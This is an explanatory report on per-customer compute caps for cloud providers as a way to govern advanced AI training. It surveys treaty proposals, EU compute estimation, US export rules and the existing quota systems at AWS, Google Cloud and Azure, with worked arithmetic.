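# Per-customer compute caps enforced by cloud providers

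## What a per-customer compute cap is and why it has been proposed

A per-customer compute cap is a limit on the computing power that a data center company may rent to any one customer. It applies to the specialised chips used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The company operating the chips would have to refuse further requests from a customer who had reached the limit. Cloud companies already limit customers' accounts for commercial and operational reasons, but these caps are meant to keep a customer from renting enough chips to train a very powerful AI system without permission.

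Per-customer compute caps come from proposals to slow or halt the most advanced AI development by controlling hardware. Some of these proposals would ban large collections of AI chips outside licensed or monitored data centers. Such a ban restricts possession of chips, but much of the AI industry rents its chips from others.

### Chips, clusters and rental

An accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that AI needs. The best-known kinds are the graphics processing unit (GPU), which comes mostly from Nvidia, and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). A current AI model consists of numbers called parameters or weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. Running or training a model means multiplying and adding enormous quantities of numbers, and an accelerator does many of these calculations at the same time.

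Engineers count this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can do each second, written FLOP/s. Policy documents often measure chips against Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s (a million billion operations a second) on 16-bit numbers. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

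Accelerators sit in servers, often eight to a server for the H100. A cluster is a group of servers with fast connections, so they can work on one job together. A data center is the facility that houses clusters and supplies their power and cooling.

Training sets a model's parameters. Software runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, changes the parameters slightly, and repeats this a huge number of times. Pre-training gives the model its general abilities, and post-training then adapts it. No single machine could train a large model in a reasonable time, so engineers spread the work over thousands of accelerators. These have to exchange parameter updates repeatedly, so a training cluster needs very fast links among a large number of chips. The policy researchers Heim and Egan (2023) calculated in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service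 (IaaS)* that a run of 10^26 FLOP within 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s working at 40% of their peak speed, and would cost at least $350 million on rented machines.

Inference is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a question. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run. A popular service may still use more computation for inference in total than its model took to train, but it can run many copies of the model that need not be near one another.

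Renting machines of this sort is usually called Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS), or more loosely the cloud. The customer requests machines over the internet, controls them for hours or months, installs its own software and pays by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour). The operator keeps the machines in its own building and can switch them off. Customers do not usually share an accelerator, so the chip-hours billed give a reasonable upper limit on how much a customer could have computed. A subscription to a finished model, such as a chatbot, is different because the subscriber receives answers and never controls a chip.

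Renting computing power is common because data centers are expensive to build and cheaper to run at large scale. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, Meta, Alibaba and Tencent among the biggest owners. At the time, the AI developer OpenAI depended on a partnership with Microsoft, and its competitor Anthropic had agreements with Amazon and Google. Some owners also develop AI themselves. Meta uses most of its computing power internally, and Google rents out chips and trains its own models. Heim and colleagues want rules for providers to cover this internal use too, because a company could otherwise avoid them by not classifying itself as a customer.

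### From a limit on owning chips to a limit on renting them

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a limit on possession in treaty form. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the danger that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need prior approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and the treaty's technical body could monitor them. Smaller runs would need no permission. Models that already exist when the treaty takes effect could receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training.

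The upper threshold was strict even for 2025. It was below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art that year. Scher and colleagues deliberately set it that low, partly to allow for better algorithms, which by the estimate they use reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year.

A ban on training runs is hard to enforce against chips whose location nobody knows. The draft therefore also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities, and it treats chips in separate places as one set if fast network links join them. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips work with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and reach half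 their peak speed. Under these assumptions, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the lower training threshold of 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach the upper one of 10^24, which makes the upper threshold impractical to cross with unmonitored chips.

A customer who owns no chips but rents 1,024 H100s inside a monitored facility would, on the same assumptions, reach 10^24 FLOP in about eleven and a half days. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan used for their 2023 estimate, the run would cost about $1.4 million. The limit on possession doesn't apply, because the chips are where the treaty requires them to be. Only a measure applied at the facility could stop the run.

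MIRI's draft treaty relies on monitoring what customers run. It provides for on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and operator declarations that the technical body can check by rerunning the job. Scher and colleagues expect remote use to continue under these conditions. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into larger data centers and would keep using them remotely. Customers in countries outside the treaty could still rent chips in member countries, though the notes to the draft mention a ban on such rentals as a possible further step. The articles on training, chip consolidation, chip production and chip use do not limit how much a single customer may rent.

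The other way is to restrict how much compute a customer can rent. This is more attractive when inspection is weak, as it probably is now. Scher and colleagues think current remote monitoring technology likely has security holes that chip owners could exploit, so verification would need either a continuous on-site presence or a shutdown of the chips until better tools exist. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that a provider could not check details such as the training data without direct access to the customer's code or data. Counting chips and hours requires much less access. If an operator has never rented a customer more than a certain amount of compute, the customer cannot have used more than that to train a model on the operator's machines, whatever software it ran.

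The drawback of a per-customer cap is that it limits legal and forbidden uses alike. A company that serves an old, legal model to millions of people may need far more chips than a forbidden training run would. A cap low enough to prevent the run would also shut down the service, unless the rules made exceptions or the cloud provider could tell the two apart. A cap seems most workable as the default for customers nobody has examined, with a higher allowance for those who have shown what they do.

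Under such a system, the data center company becomes a licensed operator that may hold more chips than the law allows anyone else, and in return it has to cap its customers' compute. A concurrency cap would limit the accelerators a customer holds at once, and a cumulative cap would limit the computation a customer receives over a stated period. The MIRI arithmetic gives a reason to want both. With only a concurrency cap, a customer could still train slowly over two years. A cumulative cap alone would let a customer use the whole allowance in a few days, leaving the operator little time to notice a problem.

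### Where the parts of the scheme come from

The case for controlling chip rentals predates the MIRI draft. In December 2023 the US Department of Commerce was taking comments on its export controls for AI chips, which restricted sales to China but did not prevent Chinese companies from renting the same chips through the cloud. In response, Heim and Egan compared selling chips with renting them out. A government can decide which country a chip is first sold to, but it has no direct control over resale, and in 2023 it had no means of governing what the chip computed or of changing the terms later. A rented chip stays with the provider, which supplies only "point-in-time computing power" and can withdraw it at any time. The provider also knows how much each customer uses, because it bills for usage. Heim and Egan add that the largest customers were unlikely to be anonymous, because anyone who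 wanted more than about 512 accelerators at that time usually had to negotiate with the provider.

The recommendation was narrower than a cap. Providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at, for example, 50% and 80% of a threshold of 10^26 operations, a figure from an executive order that the US government has since rescinded. A customer that reached the threshold would have to pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it, or lose access. A customer that passed could continue using compute beyond the threshold, unless it was on a government list of entities of concern.

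Heim and Egan argued against shutting out whole countries. They expected a blanket ban to lose American providers business, send customers to places with looser rules and push China to build up its own capacity. They also thought, in 2023, that the models of the day had not shown dangers grave enough to warrant a ban. Their worry about customers moving elsewhere has held up better, and it also counts against a general cap, because customers could avoid one country's caps by renting abroad. Scher and colleagues try to address this by making their limits global.

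Heim and colleagues carried the argument over from export controls to AI regulation at large. They describe four roles for a provider:

- Security: the provider protects models, data and algorithms against theft and attack.
- Record keeping: it stores information on who its customers are and how much they use.
- Verification: it checks identities, infers what kind of job is running and estimates how much computation the job consumed.
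- Enforcement: it restricts or ends a customer's access when the customer breaks the rules.

Caps depend mainly on enforcement. In one example from Heim and colleagues that is close to a cap, regulation could require a provider to withhold the compute for a training run above some threshold until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained approval. In other examples, the provider slows a customer's access or reduces its resources during an investigation. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as highly feasible, since providers control both the hardware and the software that manages it, and routinely cut off accounts. They found that providers could not yet act against a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. A cap applies to accounts, so it avoids this limitation. Most of the enforcement they discuss responds to a violation or a missing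 permit, and they do not propose a standing cap for every customer. They describe their paper as a contribution to debate, not a policy blueprint ready for use.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, proposes numerical limits in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that is at once highly capable, general and able to act on its own. Governments would set a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation that goes into any output of an AI model, and another of 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate of computation behind those outputs, which equals the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s.

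Aguirre's ceiling on total computation is a thousand times higher than the threshold at which MIRI would ban training. No developer had trained a model above his ceiling when he wrote, whereas the MIRI threshold would have ruled out between 50 and 100 existing models. Aguirre can set a higher number because he relies on legal liability, licensing and safety standards for much of the regulation below it. The gap matters a great deal to cloud companies because a cap on customers would have to follow from whichever threshold governments chose.

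Aguirre's limits apply to models, so a cloud company could not apply them directly to customers. He also suggests building a metered licence into the chip, which is closer to a per-customer cap. A user could perform a set amount of training or inference, and would then have to wait for a "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, to renew the permission. In effect, this is a cumulative cap.

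Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that a developer can evade per-chip meters by splitting a large run into many small ones, each under its own chip's limit. Counting compute by customer prevents this if all the small runs use one operator and one customer name. They also cite work at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in which researchers trained models across distant sites with about a hundredth of the network capacity that such training used to need, and got comparable results. If this holds for the largest models, limiting the size of any one cluster would be much less effective, and it would be more useful to count a customer's compute across all sites.

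The same paper contains the clearest proposal for a duty to refuse compute. Governments would require large cloud providers to verify every customer above a set level of compute, record what project the compute is for, and refuse to supply more than that level to unverified customers. Providers that failed to do so would face fines, access bans or prosecution. Al Ramiah and colleagues also list usage quotas among the rules a government might write, but do not explain how a provider would apply one to a customer.

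These five works each supply only parts of a system of per-customer caps, in which a licensed operator must keep each customer below a stated number of chips and a stated total of computation. Some parts are missing from all five, including a figure for how many chips one unexamined customer may rent and a rule for the period over which an operator should add up that customer's use.

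## What is counted and how high the cap is set

A limit of 1,000 chips or 10^24 FLOP is only clear once the regulator and the operator agree on how to convert chips into operations. The usual conversion multiplies four quantities:

computation (FLOP) = number of chips × time in use (seconds) × peak speed of one chip (FLOP/s) × utilization

The operator's billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet and assumes the chip's arithmetic units are never idle. Real programs run slower because a chip often has to wait for data from memory or for the result of an earlier calculation. Utilization is the fraction of the peak speed that a program reaches. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts utilization between 20% and 60% for training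 language models.

### The estimate in European law

The European Union already uses this kind of count to regulate AI developers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models in ability, which gives the developer extra duties such as evaluating the model for dangers and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models explain how to estimate the count, and their "hardware-based approach" is the formula above. A developer with several kinds of chip averages their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%.

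One of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, or 1.33 billion chip-seconds. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 50%, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The Commission also accepts an estimate based on the model's design. For many language models, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Erben and colleagues compared this method with the hardware method on 23 estimates and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A cloud operator can only use the hardware method, since it doesn't know the size of the customer's model or the amount of training data.

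An operator also doesn't know the customer's utilization unless it measures it. The cautious choice is to assume 100%, because the customer cannot have used more compute than the resulting estimate. But a customer whose true utilization is 40% would then exhaust its allowance after doing only 40% of the permitted work.

Published estimates of how many chips a training run needs can hide large differences in these assumptions. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization, but did not give a peak speed. With the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, their inputs give 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so about 38,000 chips would be enough for 10^26. Their figure of 60,000 chips requires a peak of only about 630 trillion FLOP/s. The earlier estimate by Heim and Egan, of 48,000 H100s for 60 days at 40% utilization, gives almost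 exactly 10^26 with the standard peak. A regulator who used 60,000 chips as the threshold for concern would miss a customer who did the same run with two-thirds as many.

### Number formats and H100-equivalents

A chip can process 16-bit numbers faster than 32-bit numbers, but they are less precise. Each halving of the length typically doubles the speed. The H100, for example, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. On chips designed for 4-bit numbers, the speed can double again or more.

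Number format matters for a cap because shorter operations are nearly as useful as longer ones. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. They describe 16-bit training as the industry standard, at least in public, and 8-bit training as promising. The Commission accordingly counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. An operator who calculates a ceiling from the 16-bit peak will be off by a factor of two for a customer who trains with 8-bit numbers. When a chip runs jobs in several formats, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed for the shortest one and accepting that the total may be too high.

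A compute count based on a chip's advertised speed will probably be too high. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) say in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* that no program can reach the H100's advertised 8-bit speed, and that the best sustained matrix multiplication is more than 25% slower. That would put the practical limit below about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

A cap that covers different chips also needs a common unit. H100-equivalents compare chips by their peak speed on 16-bit numbers. American export law uses total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of FLOP/s multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. The H100's 8-bit speed gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, and its 16-bit speed gives practically the same result. The two units agree as long as a chip's speed exactly doubles whenever the length of the numbers halves.

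*The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas 2025), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, uses total processing performance (TPP) to convert 50,000 H100s to 21,987 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,192 of its GB300s, so a GB300 counts as about 3.8 H100s. If a manufacturer improves a newer chip's 4-bit speed more than its 16-bit speed, TPP can overstate what the chip does for someone who trains with 16-bit numbers. A regulator's simplest option would be to publish one fixed conversion for each chip model. The operator could then express the cumulative cap as chip time without finding out which number format the customer used. At 10^15 FLOP/s per H100, a cap of 10^24 FLOP is about 278,000 H100-equivalent hours.

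### An example: 1,000 chips at once and 10^24 FLOP in 30 days

Suppose an operator limits a customer to 1,000 H100-equivalents at any moment and 10^24 FLOP in any 30 days, and counts every chip at its 16-bit peak for as long as the customer holds it. A customer that stays at the concurrency cap has 10^18 FLOP/s, so it reaches the cumulative cap after 11.6 days. Without the cumulative cap, it could do 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds).

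The cumulative cap therefore equals about 386 chips running at full speed all month. A customer with fewer chips never reaches either limit.

| Chips held without a break | Time to use 10^24 FLOP at peak | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 38.6 days | The customer stays under both caps |
| 386 | 30 days | The customer just uses up its allowance |
| 600 | 19.3 days | The cumulative cap stops the customer |
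| 1,000 | 11.6 days | The cumulative cap stops the customer |
| 5,000 | 2.3 days | The operator refuses the request at the start |

A customer who wants 5,000 chips for a single day would use 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half its monthly allowance, but would exceed the concurrency cap. A business with steady demand for 600 chips would stay under that cap but use up its monthly allowance in the third week.

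With only a concurrency cap of 1,000 chips, a customer would reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, after 116 days at peak speed or about nine and a half months at 40% utilization. Reaching 10^26 would take over three years even at peak speed. Erben and colleagues note that training the most advanced models usually takes two to four months and think it unlikely ever to exceed a year. The concurrency cap alone may therefore be enough to enforce a 10^26 threshold, but it is weak for one of 10^24 or 10^25.

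With only the cumulative cap, a customer could rent 100,000 chips and use the whole allowance in less than three hours. Unless the operator counts over a moving 30-day period, the customer could also use one month's allowance at the end of the month and the next month's right after. Another reason to track speed as well as totals, according to Heim and colleagues, is that a customer may do part of a training run with one provider and continue it with another. Neither provider would see a large total, but the number of chips rented could still reveal the run.

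Together, the two caps allow about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP over a year, since a customer can save its model at the end of one period and resume training in the next. They are therefore much looser than the MIRI treaty's ban at 10^24 FLOP. To keep a customer below 10^24 FLOP over a year, the operator would have to set the monthly cap at about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, equal to 32 H100s running constantly.

The result also depends heavily on whether the operator counts chips at peak speed or measures the operations they do. If it counts at peak speed, the cumulative cap stops every customer at the concurrency cap on the twelfth day. If it measures operations, 1,000 chips at 38.6% utilization, a normal level for training, take 30 days to use up the allowance. The cumulative cap would then hardly affect many customers at the concurrency cap, and wouldn't affect the less efficient ones at all. A customer training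 in 8-bit numbers could do up to twice as many operations in the same chip time, which is a reason to set the allowance lower than the 16-bit arithmetic suggests.

### Capping all compute or only training

The cap is meant to prevent dangerous training runs, but a cap on only the compute a customer uses for training would be hard to enforce. The cloud provider would have to know which jobs are training, which is difficult from outside. It would also need a definition of training, and existing definitions differ.

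The Commission starts from the AI Act, under which training compute includes activities meant to improve the model before release. A developer that generates synthetic (artificial) training data with another model and keeps the data private must count the computation for all of it, including samples it throws away. The developer doesn't have to count failed experiments or the training of a larger model whose outputs it uses to teach a smaller one (distillation). Erben and colleagues would mostly leave synthetic data out because a developer can reuse it for other models, though they acknowledge that the Act mentions it. Anthony Aguirre's much broader definition, in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, covers every computation that could have changed the model's output, going back through earlier models to the point where a person made a significant change to the input.

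| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Keep the Future Human | Cap on all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts | Mostly does not count | Counts | Counts |
| Training the larger model in distillation | Does not count | Does not count, but running it may | Counts | Counts if the operator hosted it |
| Trial models that the developer discards | Do not count | Do not count | Do not count | Count |
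| Answering users' questions | Does not count | Does not count | Has a separate limit on speed | Counts |

A cap on all compute removes the need for these distinctions, because the operator only adds up chip time.

A cap that counts only training can miss most of the computation used to develop a model. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves from the results of its own attempts. It played against itself and searched through possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that this search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on the move afterwards took only 10^11. A rule that counted only the changes to the model's parameters would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Language model developers increasingly use similar methods, and much of the computation looks like inference because the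 model is producing text. A training-only cap would give them a reason to classify as much of it as possible as inference.

Other kinds of post-training use almost no compute. For Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI, Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of tuning to human preferences took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for training the original model. A single H100 could do that tuning in about six days at peak speed, so neither kind of cap would stop it.

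A cap on all compute also limits companies that only run models for users. Producing one token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so a model with 405 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10^14, ignoring the compute needed to read the question. Assuming the chips reach 10% of their peak speed on this work, though the figure varies widely, the example allowance of 10^24 FLOP covers about four million answers a day. That is enough for most businesses, but a service with ten million users who each ask one question a day would exceed it.

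How often this would happen depends on how developers divide their compute between training, experiments and inference, and they publish very little about this split. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only company with a recently released reasoning model that had shared detailed information on its training methods or compute allocation. The AlphaGo Zero and Tülu figures are so far apart that a general ratio between the stages would probably be misleading anyway.

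A cap on all compute still seems the better default. The companies it would hurt most are large and few, so it is practical to consider each of them for a higher allowance. Heim and colleagues also give a reason to limit inference, which a training-only cap would not cover. The compute a customer spends on inference is related to how many copies of a model it runs and how fast they work, so if the model can do serious harm, more compute may mean more harm.

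### Whether computation is the right thing to limit

People want to limit FLOP because they are concerned about what AI systems can do, which compute measures only indirectly. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that training compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" (quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*).

The reasons for using training compute anyway are mostly practical. Developers can estimate it before training begins, but they can only test a model's abilities once the model exists. MIRI, explaining its treaty thresholds, adds that by then it might be too late to contain a dangerous system. Erben and colleagues also point out that outside parties such as cloud providers can check the amount of compute, and that large amounts are expensive, so a threshold mainly affects well-funded companies. They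 consider training compute the best proxy available before a model's release.

Ability now depends less closely on compute, however. For years, developers got most of their gains from larger pre-training runs. Erben and colleagues list several changes: models such as OpenAI's o1 do better by computing for longer when they answer a question, developers train on synthetic data from other models, and reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to run the model. These changes are a bigger problem for a cap on training than for a cap on all compute, which also counts the extra compute used to answer questions. But under either cap, a customer who starts with a capable model that someone else trained can avoid most of the compute needed to build one.

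MIRI concludes that nobody knows how much computation a dangerously capable system would need, and that this is a reason to set a low threshold. Researchers have found "scaling laws" that predict how a model's error in guessing the next word falls as compute grows, but it is hard to tell from that error alone whether the model can, for instance, design a weapon or do AI research. The laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, and both are improving rapidly.

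A fixed cap also becomes looser as algorithms improve. MIRI thinks the recent trend is much faster than the threefold yearly gain that its treaty thresholds allow for. Even at threefold, a customer with 10^24 FLOP could do after two years what took 9 × 10^24 at the start. To hold capability constant, a regulator would by then have to cut the example allowance to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or from an average of 386 chips to 43. After three years the average would be 14 chips, and the cap would start to constrain ordinary universities and small companies.

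Those who favour thresholds answer that governments can revise them. Under Aguirre's scheme, an international agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers can prove their systems safe. Erben and colleagues recommend regular reviews and would use thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than to track a fixed level of ability. This suits the EU, whose regulators want to examine whichever models lead the field. It doesn't help a cap meant to keep a particular ability out of reach, since that ability takes less compute every year. MIRI's draft treaty deals with this more directly by restricting research on new algorithms, and its inspectors would check that monitored training runs use only methods that existed before the treaty.

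One reader of MIRI's explanation thought it possible that someone could build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about 28 hours. If so, enforcement would be hopeless, because any cap low enough to prevent it would put cloud providers out of business. A per-customer cap is useful only if dangerous systems need far more compute than ordinary customers do, and if that remains true for long enough to matter. MIRI's proposal is explicitly a gamble on something like this.

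### Numerical allocations in American export law

The United States came closest to fixed allocations in January 2025, with the Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule, written by the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), left the United States and 18 close allies largely unrestricted and continued to bar sales to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. For all other countries, it set limits in total processing performance (TPP). Patel and colleagues converted these limits into H100-equivalents, as did Harithas. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) gives the default allocation per country as 790 million TPP.

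| Recipient | Limit in H100-equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| One customer, without a licence | 1,699 (26.9 million TPP) | Each calendar year |
| One country | 49,901 (790 million TPP) | 2025 to 2027 in total |
| One country with a security agreement with the US | 99,802 | 2025 to 2027 in total |
| One company with special approval, in one country | About 320,000 | By the end of 2027, in stages |

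The customer limit resembled a concurrency cap, but it applied to buying chips. Buyers kept their chips and received a new allowance each year, so one buyer could have had about 5,100 H100-equivalents after three years. The allocations did not limit total computation. At peak speed, a single year's allowance of 1,699 H100s could do 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. Small purchases did not count towards the country's allocation, so many small buyers could together exceed it. Approved companies were also outside the country's allocation, and approval depended on security conditions. This resembles setting a low default cap and a higher one for customers who pass an examination.

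Harithas objected that the allocations would shrink as chips improved, because 1,700 H100s would soon equal fewer than 500 GB300s. He worried that the rule would hold friendly countries back and push them away from the United States. The allocation stays the same in computation, however, and shrinks only relative to what unrestricted countries can buy. A cap on dangerous training needs to limit a constant amount of computation, because a limit of 1,699 chips of any kind would have become looser with every new generation.

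The allocations never took practical effect. In May 2025, when companies were due to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips, in effect since 19 November 2026, formally repealed the per-customer and per-country allocations and removed the licence exception for small purchases. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American-owned buyers, but sets no national totals for these countries.

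The BIS rule sets a new threshold for rented compute. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if it knows that the data center provides more than 12 million TPP to a company based in, or with a parent company in, China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s. Data centers that share computing resources or workloads count as one, and the rule can also apply to chips already installed. Data centers that already serve such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect or face future export restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Applications are reviewed case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

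The rule changes BIS policy considerably. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power to a customer was not an export, because the provider ships nothing, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one, so the legal basis for the rule may be open to challenge.

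Unlike a general per-customer cap, the new threshold covers only customers connected to certain countries, and a provider can exceed it with a licence. It also limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, but not the total over time. It is unclear from the published summaries whether the threshold applies to each customer separately. The National Law Review writes of access for "a company" in the listed countries, while The Legal 500 writes of "companies", which would suggest a combined limit for all such customers of a data center. The rule mostly applies regardless of what the chips are used for, but The Vanguard USA reports an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show people on social media. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the number.

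## Limiting how many chips a customer holds at once

To enforce a concurrency cap of, say, 1,000 H100-equivalents, a cloud provider's software has to check the customer's current holdings against the cap whenever the customer asks for more chips. Cloud providers already do something similar with quotas, the per-account limits set in their software. Most of what a concurrency cap needs therefore exists, but quotas serve a different purpose and have gaps that are minor commercially but serious for a legal limit.

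### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer under a cap of 1,000 holds 600 H100s and asks for 25 more servers, each with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. By Harithas's conversion, one B200 counts as about 2.27 H100s.

1. The request reaches the operator's control software. It states the type of machine, the number, and the region, which is a group of the operator's data centers in one part of the world.
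2. The software identifies the account from its login credentials. For a legal cap it would also have to find out which customer the account belongs to.
3. The software looks up the customer's limit (1,000) and current holding (600).
4. It converts the request, which comes to about 455 H100-equivalents, and adds it to the holding. The total is 1,055, so the software refuses.
5. The customer tries again with 21 servers. The total is now 982, and the software approves the request. It immediately adds the new 382 to the customer's holding, before anyone has chosen a machine.
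6. A separate program, the scheduler, picks 21 free servers and starts them. If it can't find enough, the software cancels the request and takes the 382 off again.
7. When the customer gives the servers back, the software subtracts them from the holding.

If the customer had asked for 22 servers, the total would have been 1,000.2, or 999.5 with a conversion rate of exactly 2.27. A regulator would have to publish the rate to a fixed number of decimals, or operators would give different answers to the same request.

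The timing of steps 5 and 7 matters too. If the software adds machines to the total only once they are running, a customer can send several requests in quick succession, and the software will approve each one based on the old total. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, doesn't count machines that are still starting up, according to *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*. AWS may guard against rapid requests in some other way, but a legal cap should count machines from the moment of approval. The software should also wait until a machine has stopped before subtracting it. AWS does roughly this for spot machines, which are spare capacity that the provider may take back. According to AWS's *Spot Instance Limits*, a spot machine the customer has shut down can keep counting until AWS detects the shutdown and closes the request.

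### Why the check comes before scheduling

Steps 1 to 5 are admission control, and step 6 is scheduling. Google separates the two in Borg, the system that runs most of its internal software. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes the system after a decade of use. Each Borg user has a quota of processors, memory and other resources, usually for a period of months. Borg rejects a job that exceeds the quota as soon as the user submits it. Jobs that pass go into a queue, and the scheduler later finds machines with enough room and chooses among them.

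The scheduler would be a bad place for a cap because its task is to find free machines, and when demand is low it can find them for almost any request. A Borg scheduler also handles only one "cell", typically about 10,000 machines in a single building, and needs no information about what the same user runs elsewhere.

Borg's scheduler also places the parts of a job one at a time. If it enforced the cap, a customer who was 300 chips below the cap and asked for 400 might receive 300 and then wait for the rest. Training software usually needs all its machines before it can start, so those 300 chips would sit idle while still counting toward the cap.

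Microsoft's cloud, Azure, checks quota and available capacity separately, according to Microsoft's *Check vCPU quotas*, so a request within the quota can still fail because the region is full. Similarly, a cap in admission control limits how many chips a customer may hold but doesn't guarantee that those chips are available.

In Borg, Google gives every user an unlimited quota at the lowest priority, where jobs run only on resources that higher-priority jobs don't need. This puts idle machines to use, but a legal cap would have to drop the unlimited quota and count low-priority chips like any others.

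### Quotas at AWS, Google Cloud and Azure

AWS sets a separate quota for each account in each region, measured in virtual processors (vCPUs), which are shares of a server's ordinary processors, rather than in accelerators. AWS's documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud lists a default quota of zero for the P family of machines, which contains the Nvidia GPUs used for training, and the Trn family, which contains Amazon's own training chips. A new customer must therefore ask before renting one. After that, AWS raises quotas automatically as the customer's usage grows, and the customer can request more at any time. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, a launch fails if it would take the account over its quota.

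The number of vCPUs is a poor measure of AI computing power. In an example from AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase*, 192 vCPUs are enough for two servers of the older p4d type or one of the newer p6-b200 type. The two p4d servers contain 16 of Nvidia's A100 chips, equivalent to about 5 H100s in total. The p6-b200 server contains eight B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s. A customer could more than triple its computing power by switching servers without asking for a larger quota, and AWS recommends such switching to customers who want to test several types.

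Google Cloud counts the accelerators themselves. It sets a quota for each GPU model in each region for every project, the unit customers use to organise their work. New accounts and projects also have a limit on their total GPUs across all regions, according to Google Cloud's *Allocation quotas*. A request has to fit within both limits. Similar limits apply to vCPUs, so a project with room for 48 more vCPUs in one region but only 32 across all regions can start only 32.

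Of the limits at the three companies, Google's all-regions limit comes closest to a concurrency cap. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user who wanted a single GPU to adapt a Korean text-to-speech model complained that this limit was zero. The settings page offered a new value "between 0 and 0", and the system automatically rejected a request made by another route. This is one person's account of a commercial decision, but it shows that Google's software can hold a project to a fixed number of chips worldwide.

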